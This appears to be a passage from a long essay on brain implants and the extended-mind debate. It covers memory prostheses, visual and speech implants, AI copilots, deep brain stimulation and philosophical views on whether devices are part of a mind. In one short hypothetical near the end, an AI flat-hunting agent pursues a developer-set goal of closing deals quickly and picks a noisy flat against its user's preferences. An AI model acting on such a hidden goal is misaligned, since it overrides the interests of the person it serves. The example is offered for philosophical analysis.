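The hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe, helps turn experiences into memories a person can recall later. Inside it, signals pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. Teams at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest have built a device that imitates this step. Electrodes record which CA3 cells fire, a program predicts how CA1 cells should respond, and other electrodes stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern. The aim is to restore the output of a damaged region and send it on to the next one, according to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling*.

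#### How the program predicts firing

Cutsuridis (2019), in *Memory Prosthesis*, lists the parts of the model. For each CA1 cell, the program calculates

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t),

and the model cell fires whenever w reaches a threshold θ. Here u is the combined effect of recent spikes from many CA3 cells, a is the after-effect of the cell's own last spike, and ε is random noise. The effect of the CA3 spikes is not a simple sum, because two spikes close together may do more or less than twice as much as one. The researchers fit these effects to recordings from each animal or patient.

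In an invented example, the threshold is 1, the CA3 spikes contribute 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the cell has not fired recently, a is 0 and the noise has to add at least 0.2, which happens about 21% of the time. If the cell has just fired and a is −0.3, the noise has to add at least 0.5, which happens about 2% of the time. The program repeats this calculation for each cell from moment to moment to produce a pattern of pulses, and it has no information about what the memory is of.

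#### Results in rats

In the memory task described in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a rat presses the one lever available, waits 1 to 30 seconds while poking its nose into a hole on the opposite wall, and then has to press the other lever when both appear. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues used a drug to disrupt the link between CA3 and CA1, and the rats did much worse. Stimulating CA1 in the predicted patterns restored much of their performance. It also improved the memory of rats that had not received the drug.

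Cutsuridis puts the success rate at over 90% with the device and under 50% without it, but the 2011 report does not give these figures. A rat that guessed would be right half the time. He also points out that the device handled only one task in well-trained animals and, unlike the tissue it imitated, could not learn from experience.

In a later experiment, the researchers recorded patterns from trained rats during long delays and delivered them to rats that had never faced a delay. Those rats did better with the patterns than without them. A pattern from one brain can therefore help another, at least in a task this simple.

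#### Results in people

The first human trial involved eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports the results of two tests. In the first, participants looked at a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five others. Stimulation with their own predicted patterns improved their scores by 37%. In the second, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their scores by 35%. These are relative gains, so someone who went from 50% correct to 67.5% would have improved by 35%.

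The timing of the pulses appears to matter, since random patterns in the same trial left memory unchanged or made it worse. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that constant high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus also often impairs memory. They warn that nobody has established whether the 2018 result holds for larger groups and other tasks.

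Some later trials also used a second program, which worked out a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, combined results from both programs and grouped the patients by whether they had ever injured their heads:

| History | Patients | Correct without stimulation | Correct with the intended pattern | Correct with a random or wrong-category pattern |
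|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or milder injuries | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 61.8% |
| Serious injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 60.2% |

The researchers concluded that people with head injuries benefited more, but in these combined figures the intended pattern added about ten percentage points in every group. The groups differed mainly in how much the wrong patterns hurt them. The researchers also left out pictures of buildings because the fixed patterns had worsened memory for those pictures. This may make the average gain look larger than it was.

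*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) tested only the fixed patterns, in 14 patients. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, memory was significantly better with stimulation than without it in nine and significantly worse in five. Nearly all the gains were in patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. With only six or seven stimulated trials per category, the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. A few of the 67 comparisons would also probably look significant by luck. The human evidence therefore suggests that imitating the brain's own patterns can help some people remember, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

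In another approach, a program controls only when the brain is stimulated, and the brain supplies the content of the memory. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues trained a program on recordings from 25 patients to detect moments when they were unlikely to remember a word. Stimulating the side of the temporal lobe at those moments improved recall by about 15%. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* also reports better recall when stimulation was triggered this way, and that the benefit depends on the timing.

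#### Whether anyone would feel this step

People experience what they are trying to remember, and later the memory itself, but they do not notice the hippocampus passing signals from CA3 to CA1. In 1953, surgeons removed much of both hippocampi from Henry Molaison, known as H.M. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still held conversations and felt pain and amusement. The hippocampus is evidently not necessary for experience in general, though it may contribute to some experiences, such as vividly reliving a past event.

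If the program that predicts CA1 firing is unconscious, its role is enough to explain why, because the living cells may do the same job without anyone feeling it. The patients' better scores don't show whether silicon could do a job that people do feel.

### Electrodes in the visual cortex

Visual implants stimulate parts of the brain more closely tied to experience. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years because of damage to her optic nerves. Surgeons placed a square of 96 tiny electrodes in her right visual cortex for six months. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, current through 88 of them made her see phosphenes, spots of light with no source in the outside world. Electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots.

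The researchers made simple shapes by stimulating several electrodes together. After training, the woman could locate objects and recognise some letters. *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses* reports that she recognised five of the 26: I, L, C, V and O. It also reports that people with this type of implant describe the spots as flickering, pinpoint stars, some coloured and some not. This is clearly visual experience, though far from ordinary sight, and a computer determined much of its content.

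However, the computer took over from her eye and optic nerve, not from her visual cortex. The implant needs living cortex to stimulate, and He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, write that cortical implants may suit most kinds of acquired blindness except those caused by damage to the cortex itself.

An experiment without implants supports the same conclusion. In 2000 Alan Cowey and Vincent Walsh applied magnetic pulses to the heads of people with different kinds of blindness. A man whose eyes no longer worked but whose cortex was intact saw vivid phosphenes, while a blindsight patient who had lost the main visual area on one side saw none in his blind field. A later experiment produced some there by stimulating both hemispheres, so the main visual area may not always be necessary, but the effect still depended on living cortex elsewhere.

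Researchers are changing the electrical pulses from visual implants to improve the images people see. One reported method activates electrodes in quick succession, as if drawing a letter on the palm, and lets people distinguish shapes such as Z and W. In a *Brain–Computer Interfaces* study of three blind volunteers, the experimenters adjusted the current based on what the volunteers said they saw. Implants that stimulate the cortical area for touch work in much the same way. In one study, participants adjusted the pulses themselves and could distinguish sensations such as warm, cool and smooth.

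The living brain may also change during a trial. Alfaro, Soo and colleagues (2026) report in *The unexpected sight* that visual function improved after stimulation of the visual cortex. Such an improvement is in the patient's own visual system, so researchers have to measure it separately to determine how much of what the patient sees comes from the implant.

### Speech implants

The visual implants send signals into the brain, while speech implants read signals from it. Most speech implants use a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow one another, to help determine what the user says.

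In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. His speech had become very hard to understand. Their system works in four steps:

1. The man tries to say a sentence, and 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex record the activity.
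2. A neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting at each moment.
3. Language models combine these estimates with the likelihood of different word sequences in English.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a computer reads the finished sentence aloud in a voice modelled on recordings made before his illness.

On the first day, with a vocabulary of 50 words, the system got 99.6% of words right. On the second day, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 90.2% right. Its accuracy later held at about 97.5% for more than eight months after surgery. The man used it for over 248 hours of conversation, at about 32 words a minute.

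#### How much the language model contributes

Suppose that the man tries to say "my back hurts", and that the brain signals slightly favour "pack", by three to two. If the language model rates "back" as 50 times more likely in that sentence, the combined odds are

(2/3) × 50 ≈ 33 to 1

in favour of "back". The computer's knowledge of English has settled the word, and correctly. If a heavy rucksack really was the problem, the same knowledge would have produced an error.

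The man composed every sentence, and the model only helped to identify which one, much as a listener in a noisy room uses knowledge of English to work out what a friend has said without becoming the author of the remark. Measured in bits, though, the model's contribution can look very large. Picking one of 125,000 equally likely words takes about 17 bits, but ordinary English needs only about 5 bits a word, by the estimate that Zheng and Meister used for their typist. Knowledge of the language can therefore supply about 12 of the 17 bits, a digital share of 70% by this measure.

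The computer's role would be different if it suggested whole replies and the user picked one. It would then do work that people normally do themselves, partly consciously, when they think of what to say.

#### A voice without a language model

In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues gave the same man a system that turns his brain signals directly into sound, with a delay too short to disrupt speech. It does not use a language model to pick words. He could stress a word, raise his pitch to ask a question and sing short melodies. Listeners understood about 60% of the words the system produced, compared with 4% of his unaided speech. The system is much less accurate than the text system, but it leaves more of the result under his control from moment to moment.

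#### Inner speech

Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested whether an implant could decode words that people only imagined saying. The four participants had severe paralysis from ALS or a stroke and had electrodes in the motor cortex. Imagined speech produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. The system decoded imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy.

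It could also pick up some inner speech that the researchers had not asked for, such as some of the numbers participants thought while counting shapes on a screen. To protect privacy, the researchers tested a lock that opened only when the user silently thought of a passphrase. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, gives the phrase as "chitty chitty bang bang". The system recognised it more than 98% of the time.

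People experience inner speech, so this implant connects with a conscious process more directly than the memory prosthesis does. But the program decodes the inner speech only after the person's brain has produced it, so the implant picks up part of a thought without contributing to the thinking.

### An AI copilot for movement

Movement implants usually decode a direction or a grip and pass it to a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI copilot also tries to infer the user's goal and help them reach it.

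In 2025 Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested two copilots with three people without paralysis and one man with paralysis. A cap of electrodes on the scalp, rather than an implant, recorded their brain activity. In one task, they moved a cursor to targets on a screen and held it there. The man with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed without the copilot. In the other task, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions. The copilot combined the decoded brain signals with camera images of the blocks to infer which block the participant wanted to move and where. The man with paralysis finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it.

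The man had the goal, while the computer worked out many of the details of the movement. Similarly, a healthy person reaching for a cup is aware of wanting the cup but not of the commands that the cerebellum and spinal cord help send to dozens of muscles. If a copilot that fills in such details is unconscious, it is unconscious because of its role.

In this study the researchers assigned the targets, so they could check whether the copilot had guessed the user's goal correctly. At home, only the user would know. The copilot might wrongly pick up a cup the user had only glanced at, and a thirsty user might accept the result as what they had wanted.

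### When an action feels like one's own

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the sense of agency. Several experiments suggest that it depends more on whether the result matches what people were trying to do than on whether they experience each step of the work. People may therefore not feel less agency as a computer does more.

In 2022 Andrea Serino and colleagues studied a man with tetraplegia who had an implant in his motor cortex. A computer decoded the hand movement he was attempting and stimulated his forearm muscles to produce it. Sometimes the researchers made his hand perform a different movement, or showed him a different one on a screen. He felt more in control when what he saw and felt matched what he had attempted. In 2015 Nathan Evans and colleagues studied healthy people using an electrode cap and also found that their sense of agency depended mainly on what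 they saw happen.

Help from a computer can even strengthen the feeling of control. In another 2015 study, Wen Wen and colleagues asked people to steer a dot to a target with a keyboard. In one condition, the computer blocked their wrong key presses without their knowledge. Fewer of their key presses moved the dot, but they did better and felt more in control. The study didn't involve brain implants, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in someone who had used a copilot for years.

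Direct stimulation of the brain can separate the feeling of making a movement from the movement itself. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the cortex of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, patients felt a desire to move, and at higher currents some believed they had moved although their muscles had not. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved a limb or their mouth but denied having moved.

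Users of speech implants also care about how the output sounds. The man in the UC Davis study said the synthetic voice made him happy and felt like his real one. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes how much it means to patients to hear a voice like the one they had before their illness or injury. But a familiar voice is weak evidence that the user chose the words, since a computer could use the same voice to read out a sentence the user had never thought of.

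A user's sense that an action is theirs is therefore good evidence that the device is carrying out their intentions well, but not that they experience the computer's part of the work.

### How stimulation patients describe themselves

Deep brain stimulation sends regular electrical pulses through electrodes far below the brain's surface. It mainly treats movement disorders, and the pulses do not carry thoughts or memories. Some patients still feel that it has changed who they are.

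In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and again 18 to 24 months after it. Stimulation had greatly improved their movement, but about two thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. One compared herself to an electric doll. In a 2017 study, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Many of them felt instead that it had made them more themselves, because the disorder had kept them from acting as they wished.

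The pulses are only one possible cause. People with Parkinson's disease usually take less medication after surgery, and a sudden recovery can disrupt lives and marriages that had adapted to the illness. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that claims about stimulation changing people's personality went well beyond the evidence from the few studies that had measured it.

In some cases, the link with the pulses is clearer. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 59-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never been much of a music lover. Some months after his stimulator was switched on, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, was deeply moved, and began listening almost exclusively to Cash. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before. He experienced the fondness as his own, and in a sense it was, because his brain produced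 it. The stimulator, which contained no information about Cash, had changed the conditions in which his brain worked.

A device can matter to people even if it only gives them information. Gilbert and colleagues also interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. One woman came to feel that it was part of her, and grieved when she had to have it removed because the company ran out of money. Another patient felt less in control because of the warnings. Both had the same kind of device, so how closely a person identifies with a device depends partly on the person.

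### Implants in use by 2026

In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved the Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO), an implant made by the Chinese company Neuracle, for clinical use. Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, describes it as the first invasive brain–computer interface in the world to receive such approval. Surgeons place NEO's eight electrodes on the membrane that covers the brain rather than in the brain tissue. In trials, people paralysed by spinal injuries used it to control an air-powered glove that opened and closed their hand.

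Whether NEO was the first depends on what counts as an interface. In 2013, American regulators approved a device that records activity inside the skull, detects the start of a seizure and responds with pulses. Mo and colleagues report that it reduces seizures by a median of 40 to 60%. In 2025, the regulators also approved a form of deep brain stimulation that adjusts itself to the patient's brain activity. These devices record brain activity and stimulate the brain, but they do not let the user control a machine.

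Very few people have the newer implants. Neuralink, the best-known American company in the field, said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its device, which lets them control a computer. Surgeons had given deep brain stimulators to more than 160,000 people by 2019, and more than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses in the nerve of the inner ear. The most common devices thus either do the simplest work inside the brain or work outside it. No current implant supplies a person with reasoning, as Kurzweil's synthetic neocortex would.

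### Whether an implant has replaced tissue that produces experience

Cochlear implants are probably the most successful digital replacement for living cells. They take over from the hair cells of the inner ear, and many users follow speech well enough to talk on the phone. Retinal implants do a similar job for the eye. One that He and colleagues describe has 378 light-sensitive pixels that stimulate surviving cells in the retina, and some users have been able to read again with a zoom. Users of either device have vivid experiences, but few researchers think the cells these devices replace could produce those experiences without a brain.

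Of the implants inside the brain, the one in the rat experiment came closest to replacement, because its program did a job that a drug had stopped the animal's own cells from doing. But the cells were still there, and the stimulation worked by making living CA1 tissue fire. In 2014, *Prostheses for the will* called a human implant that would replace the hippocampal circuit hypothetical. Human trials since then have only assisted a circuit that was at least partly working. Robert Hampson, who led the 2018 trial, described the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it".

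An implant can even affect whether someone is conscious without producing the experience. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues put electrodes in the central thalamus of a 38-year-old man who had been in a minimally conscious state for six years after a head injury. During stimulation he was more alert and could name objects, chew and swallow food. The stimulator, which nobody supposes was conscious, seems to have helped surviving parts of his brain work together.

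No known implant has replaced tissue that any leading theory regards as sufficient for experience, be it the back of the cortex, a workspace linking its front and back, or the upper brainstem. Living tissue could therefore account for everything implant users have felt so far. Their cases are good evidence that a computer can change what people experience and carry out what they intend, but they cannot show whether experience would survive if a chip replaced the tissue that produces it.

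## When a device counts as part of a mind

A digital component can be an unconscious part of a person's mind only if it is part of that mind at all, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Even if a pocket calculator feels nothing, few people would call it an unconscious part of its owner's mind. One epilepsy patient with a seizure-warning implant felt that the device was part of her. She may have been right, but such a feeling can be mistaken.

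### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Picturing the turn takes about a second. Pressing a button and watching the shape turn on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a player whose brain implant turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of that player's thinking. The button does the same job, and excluding it just because it is outside the skull would assume the very point in dispute.

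Clark and Chalmers propose a general rule, the parity principle, that a process outside someone's head counts as part of their thinking if it would count as such inside their head.

Their best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He hears of the exhibition too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have believed that instead and gone there, even with exactly the same brain.

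Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook adds a step to every explanation of what he does. Nobody adds a similar step for Inga by explaining her actions through her beliefs about her memory.

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of the case:

1. Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
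4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

They are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them. A fast connection is not one of the conditions. If Inga's friend Lucy had a poor link between her memory and the rest of her brain, she would still believe whatever she could recall without difficulty.

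### Whether being connected makes something a part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark of concluding that an object is part of a mind because it is connected to one in a certain way. The nerve cells connected to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

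Clark answers in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron in the visual cortex doesn't think either, but it is still part of the mind because it belongs to a system that thinks. In his view, connecting an object to such a system makes it part of the system only if the connection lets the object do the right job. Otto's notebook does this job when it guides his actions the way a memory would.

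Adams and Aizawa reply that one still needs to know what makes a process mental, and they propose two requirements. First, the process must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean something only because English speakers agree on what they mean, whereas a thought about a museum needs no such agreement. Second, the process must work the way mental processes do. Human memory follows regular patterns that a notebook doesn't. For example, people tend to recall the first and last items of a list best.

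Chalmers argues in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* that both requirements are too strict. Information in a person's own memory may also get its meaning from elsewhere, namely from its relations to conscious states. If only processes that resemble human ones counted, a creature with a very different kind of memory would have no mind.

Clark's answer meets the charge that he relies on connection alone. It is less clear that the notebook does the same job as a memory. Both store an address and supply it when needed, but memories also fade and blend with one another. Whether that difference matters depends on how detailed the description of the job should be, and the parity principle does not settle that.

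#### Why implants are easier to accept than notebooks

Much of this dispute disappears when a device connects directly to the brain. Chalmers discusses Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it when an external silicon circuit takes over the missing step. Adams and Aizawa accept that the mind could extend in such a case. They hold that human minds are in fact inside the head but don't have to be, a view they call "contingent intracranialism" in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*.

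Chalmers concludes that the dispute is about perception and action. Otto has to see his notebook and write in it, while Diva's circuit exchanges signals with her brain without her perceiving or doing anything. Chalmers thinks the best objection to counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind is that a mind consists of what happens between perceiving and acting. He still rejects this boundary, because Otto's entries explain his behaviour much as beliefs do. But someone who accepts the boundary can still count Diva's circuit as part of her mind.

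### Why an unconscious part is nothing strange

Clark and Chalmers never claimed that Otto's notebook feels anything. Some philosophers object that its entries can't be mental states because they aren't experienced, but this would also exclude most of Inga's beliefs. She still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street when she is asleep or thinking about lunch, though she doesn't experience the belief then. Similarly, someone with a habit of locking the back door every night may do it while thinking about something else, and doesn't feel the habit during the day. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the self already extends beyond consciousness.

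A component that stores information is like a stored belief, because the person can bring the information to mind. A component that works out a route is less like one, because the person may never be able to bring its steps to mind. It is more like the brain processes that retrieve a name or sort out the grammar of a sentence. Clark and Chalmers count these processes as part of thinking, although people are not conscious of them. The fact that nobody experiences a component's work is therefore no reason to deny that the component is part of someone's mind.

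### Whether experience could extend too

#### Clark's argument from speed

Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, points out that the case for the extended mind concerned only unconscious states, and argues that it does not carry over to experience. He considers blind people who wear a camera connected to a pad that stimulates the skin of their back or their tongue. After practice, they report that the sensations seem more like sight than touch. The philosopher Alva Noë takes this to show that experience depends on a loop through the brain, body and world. Clark replies that the loop may only train the brain, which then produces the experience by itself. Similarly, a television picture depends from moment to moment on a transmitter that is not part of the television.

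Clark also gives a reason to think that the outside world can only be a cause. Experience may require neurons in different areas to fire together with a precision of about a thousandth of a second, perhaps to bind the features of a scene into one. The rest of the body is too slow for this. It acts as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones, just as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music but not the treble. In the simplest kind of filter, a signal of frequency f keeps a fraction

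1/√(1 + (f/f₀)²)

of its strength, where f₀ is the filter's cut-off. With an invented cut-off of 5 cycles per second, a rhythm of 40 cycles per second would keep only about 12%.

#### Vold's reply

Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argues that the parity principle works as well for experience as for belief. Clark and Chalmers had both suggested that links to the outside world carry too little information too slowly, and she considers three things this might mean:

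- Only neurons can exchange information fast enough. This is false, because computer chips already work faster.
- Neurons cannot exchange information fast enough with anything else. But what people see changes almost as soon as the world does, so information from outside must arrive quickly enough.
- Only the brain has direct access to the information. But a person's eyes have no more direct access to a tree than their glasses do.

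She adds that skilled driving is fast and largely unconscious. If speed were a reason to think that experience happens only in the head, it might be a reason to think the same of unconscious thinking, and then Otto's notebook would no longer count as part of his mind.

Her second reply doesn't quite answer Clark, because light from a tree can change what someone sees within a fraction of a second without the tree taking part in the precise timing he has in mind. Her own example is more effective. In a variation on the neuron-replacement story, doctors put the substitutes for some failing neurons in a device worn on the ear, the iCog, and connect it to the rest of the brain with a wire. The iCog could even consist of living neurons, linked to the brain by a long nerve fibre. It would be strange to say that those neurons could no longer support experience just because they were a few centimetres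 further out.

#### Chalmers's argument from direct availability

Chalmers has since given up the argument from bandwidth, partly because of Vold's criticism. Vision brings in an enormous amount of information. Attention limits how much of it a person can use, but it also limits the use of information already in the brain.

He now suggests that experience requires information to be directly available for global control, meaning it can guide reasoning, speech and action without intermediate steps. This resembles the broadcasting of information in global workspace theory. The address in Otto's notebook has to travel from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the parts of his brain that control what he does. The brain activity that accompanies an experience is already somewhere in the last part of this path.

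Chalmers argues that a stored belief guides deliberate action in two steps, first becoming available to consciousness and then guiding the action. Otto completes the first step by reading his notebook, and Chalmers thinks the entry can still count as a belief. Experience, however, must be directly available for control, so a device that Otto can use only through perception cannot be part of its basis. Chalmers does not consider this argument conclusive, since someone could deny that experience requires direct availability at all.

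#### What changes with a fast implant

A fast implant would avoid most of these objections. Clark concedes in a footnote that his conclusion holds only for ordinary people in 2009, and that a future brain–machine interface with a fast, broad connection might extend the physical basis of experience. Chalmers writes that the requirement of direct availability doesn't rule out a directly wired circuit. The boundary of perception and action doesn't rule it out either, because the person neither looks at the circuit nor operates it.

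Two difficulties remain. Someone who thinks chips are the wrong material for experience will still think so however fast the connection to the brain is. Vold's argument also cannot prove that a part with the same function makes the same contribution, because her silicon iCog example assumes it.

The other difficulty is that a fast link gives the brain only what engineers send through it. Suppose an implant compares a million routes across a city and sends the brain the words "turn left". Only those words are directly available for control. On Chalmers's account, the comparisons would be unconscious even if the chip were made of living neurons. To meet his condition, the implant would have to make its intermediate steps available to the rest of the brain as they happened.

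### Four devices compared

The table applies these views to four devices. Most of the entries are inferences from what the philosophers wrote about other cases.

| Device | Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Boundary of perception and action | Adams and Aizawa | Could experience extend to it, by Chalmers's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a phone | Usually a tool | Tool | Tool | No |
| Implant that answers in inner speech | Part, if the person relies on it and trusts it | Part | Unclear | Only to steps it makes directly available |
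| Hippocampal prosthesis | Part while it is running | Part | Probably a part | Not ruled out, but people don't seem to feel this step |
| Remote agent with its own goals | Another agent, though it may store some of the person's beliefs | Another agent | Another agent | No |

#### A chatbot on a phone

A phone is nearly always at hand, so a chatbot can be as available as Otto's notebook, but trust is a problem. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail their conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. A careful user checks a chatbot's answers, and cannot have accepted most of them in the past because they are new. Oddly, the conditions make a chatbot more clearly part of a gullible person's mind than of a sceptical one's. A file of the user's own notes that the chatbot looks up for them is a better candidate.

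In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their brains, and that generative AI continues this. He cites evidence that professional Go players made better and more original moves after a computer beat the best of them, which suggests that AI can broaden human thinking as well as replace it. He also says that people will need to get better at judging when to trust such systems.

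This advice doesn't fit well with the third of the 1998 conditions, that Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook. The condition may need loosening, because people sometimes doubt their own memories, and a memory is still part of someone's mind when they check it against a photograph.

Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also writes new material. If it finishes someone's sentences in an email and they accept most of its suggestions, it is hard to say either that they composed the message alone or that they merely used a tool. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for cases like this, between creating something under one's own direction and extending one's thinking into an outside object.

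#### An implant that answers in inner speech

Current implants can detect some inner speech but cannot produce it. Suppose one could, and a man wondering what 17 times 23 is heard "391" in his own inner voice. The device would be constantly available, and he would probably accept its answer as readily as one he had worked out himself. The same program would seem less trustworthy on a phone. The answer would not meet the condition that he had accepted it in the past, but that condition suits stored beliefs better than calculations. By the parity principle, the calculation is part of his thinking, because it would be if his neurons had done it.

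How the device worked would matter to Adams and Aizawa. Diva's circuit restores what her brain used to do, whereas a language model might reach its answers quite differently from a brain, and it is disputed whether its internal states mean anything apart from human conventions. If the man heard the answer in a stranger's voice, he might also treat it as something he had been told, which would make the device more like something he perceives than part of his mind.

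He would experience the words in every version of the story, but hearing the answer would not make the calculation conscious.

#### A hippocampal prosthesis

The prosthesis, which imitates one signalling step inside the hippocampus, comes closest to Diva's circuit. Nobody consults it or decides to trust it, so most of Otto's conditions hardly apply, but it helps store a memory and would count as part of that process if it were made of cells. The human trials used it only briefly, but that need not matter, because Clark and Chalmers say that while a memory module is plugged in, the processes involving it would be as much a part of someone's thinking "as if they had been there all along".

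However, being inside the skull is not enough to make a device part of a mind. A deep brain stimulator that sends out regular pulses can change a person's mood or taste in music, but it doesn't store or work out anything for them. It is more like the blood supply, which Adams and Aizawa use as an example of something that thinking depends on but that isn't part of thinking.

#### A remote agent with its own goals

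Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can hold another's beliefs. A waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes might do this, and so might a secretary, if the customer or employer trusts and relies on them enough. Vold points out that the two people still have separate minds. An AI agent could likewise store some of a person's beliefs and preferences while being an agent in its own right.

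Suppose a woman sends an AI agent to find her a flat. It has information about her budget and her dislike of noise, but its developers have also given it the goal of closing deals quickly, and it takes a flat above a bar. Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because that gave the simplest explanation of what he did. The simplest explanation of the agent's choice involves a goal the woman doesn't have, which counts against treating the agent as part of her mind. Zed Adams and Maher hold in *Cognitive Spread* that a mind spreads across a connected system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its meaningful activity. This suggests a similar verdict, since the woman would more likely complain about the agent's choice than defend it as her own.

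The agent is not part of her mind, whether or not it is conscious. Any experience it had would be separate from hers, and a lack of experience would not make it an unconscious part of her mind.

Clark holds that human thinking stays centred on the living organism even when it extends beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this by describing systems with a machine at the centre and people as the extension. If an AI agent ran a woman's whole search for a home and only asked her now and then whether she minded stairs, she might be more a part of its thinking than it was of hers.

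## What a growing unconscious share would mean for the person

A woman whose AI agent runs her whole search for a home has a large digital share by some measures, even though her brain is intact. She could reach the same share with an implant that works alongside her brain, or with chips that take over most of its work. To compare these cases, we can assume for now that digital components feel nothing, whether because of their role or their material, and count the cognitive work an ordinary brain does in a day as one unit.

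### Three ways to reach a share of 99%

| Course | Done by the brain | Done by digital components | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 unit | 99 units | 99% |
| Replacement | 0.01 units | 0.99 units | 99% |
| Delegation | 1 decision in 100 | 99 decisions in 100 | 99% |

In the addition case, the share is high only because the components do so much. The brain still does its full unit of work, so the woman may feel everything she felt before. If engineers enlarged the components to 999 units, the share would rise to 99.9% without taking anything away from her. The components' answers would change what she thought about, but she would still think with the same brain.

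In the replacement, chips have taken over all but 1% of the brain's work. Her experience need not fall to exactly 1%, because experience does not seem to depend equally on everything the brain does. If the surviving tissue were a piece of cerebellum, she would probably feel nothing. If it were the upper brainstem and Merker is right, she might keep a basic kind of feeling.

A person can delegate deliberation to a machine without surgery, leaving her brain intact. She still tastes her breakfast and worries about the rent, but she seldom experiences weighing one option against another. At first she could take the work back whenever she liked, but after some years she might find that she could no longer do it well.

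There is some evidence that this happens. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who relied on a language model to write essays gradually became less original and remembered less of their own work. Poor recall doesn't show that a skill has declined, since people have trouble remembering sentences they didn't write. Taking the tool away is a better test, and the MIT team did this too, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session.

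Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported stronger evidence in 2025 from Polish clinics where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, so the AI may not explain the whole drop. If it explains even part of the drop, a few months of delegation can weaken a skill that took years to learn. A person could then come to depend on a digital addition that was harmless at first, even if they lost no neurons.

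### Whether the person survives

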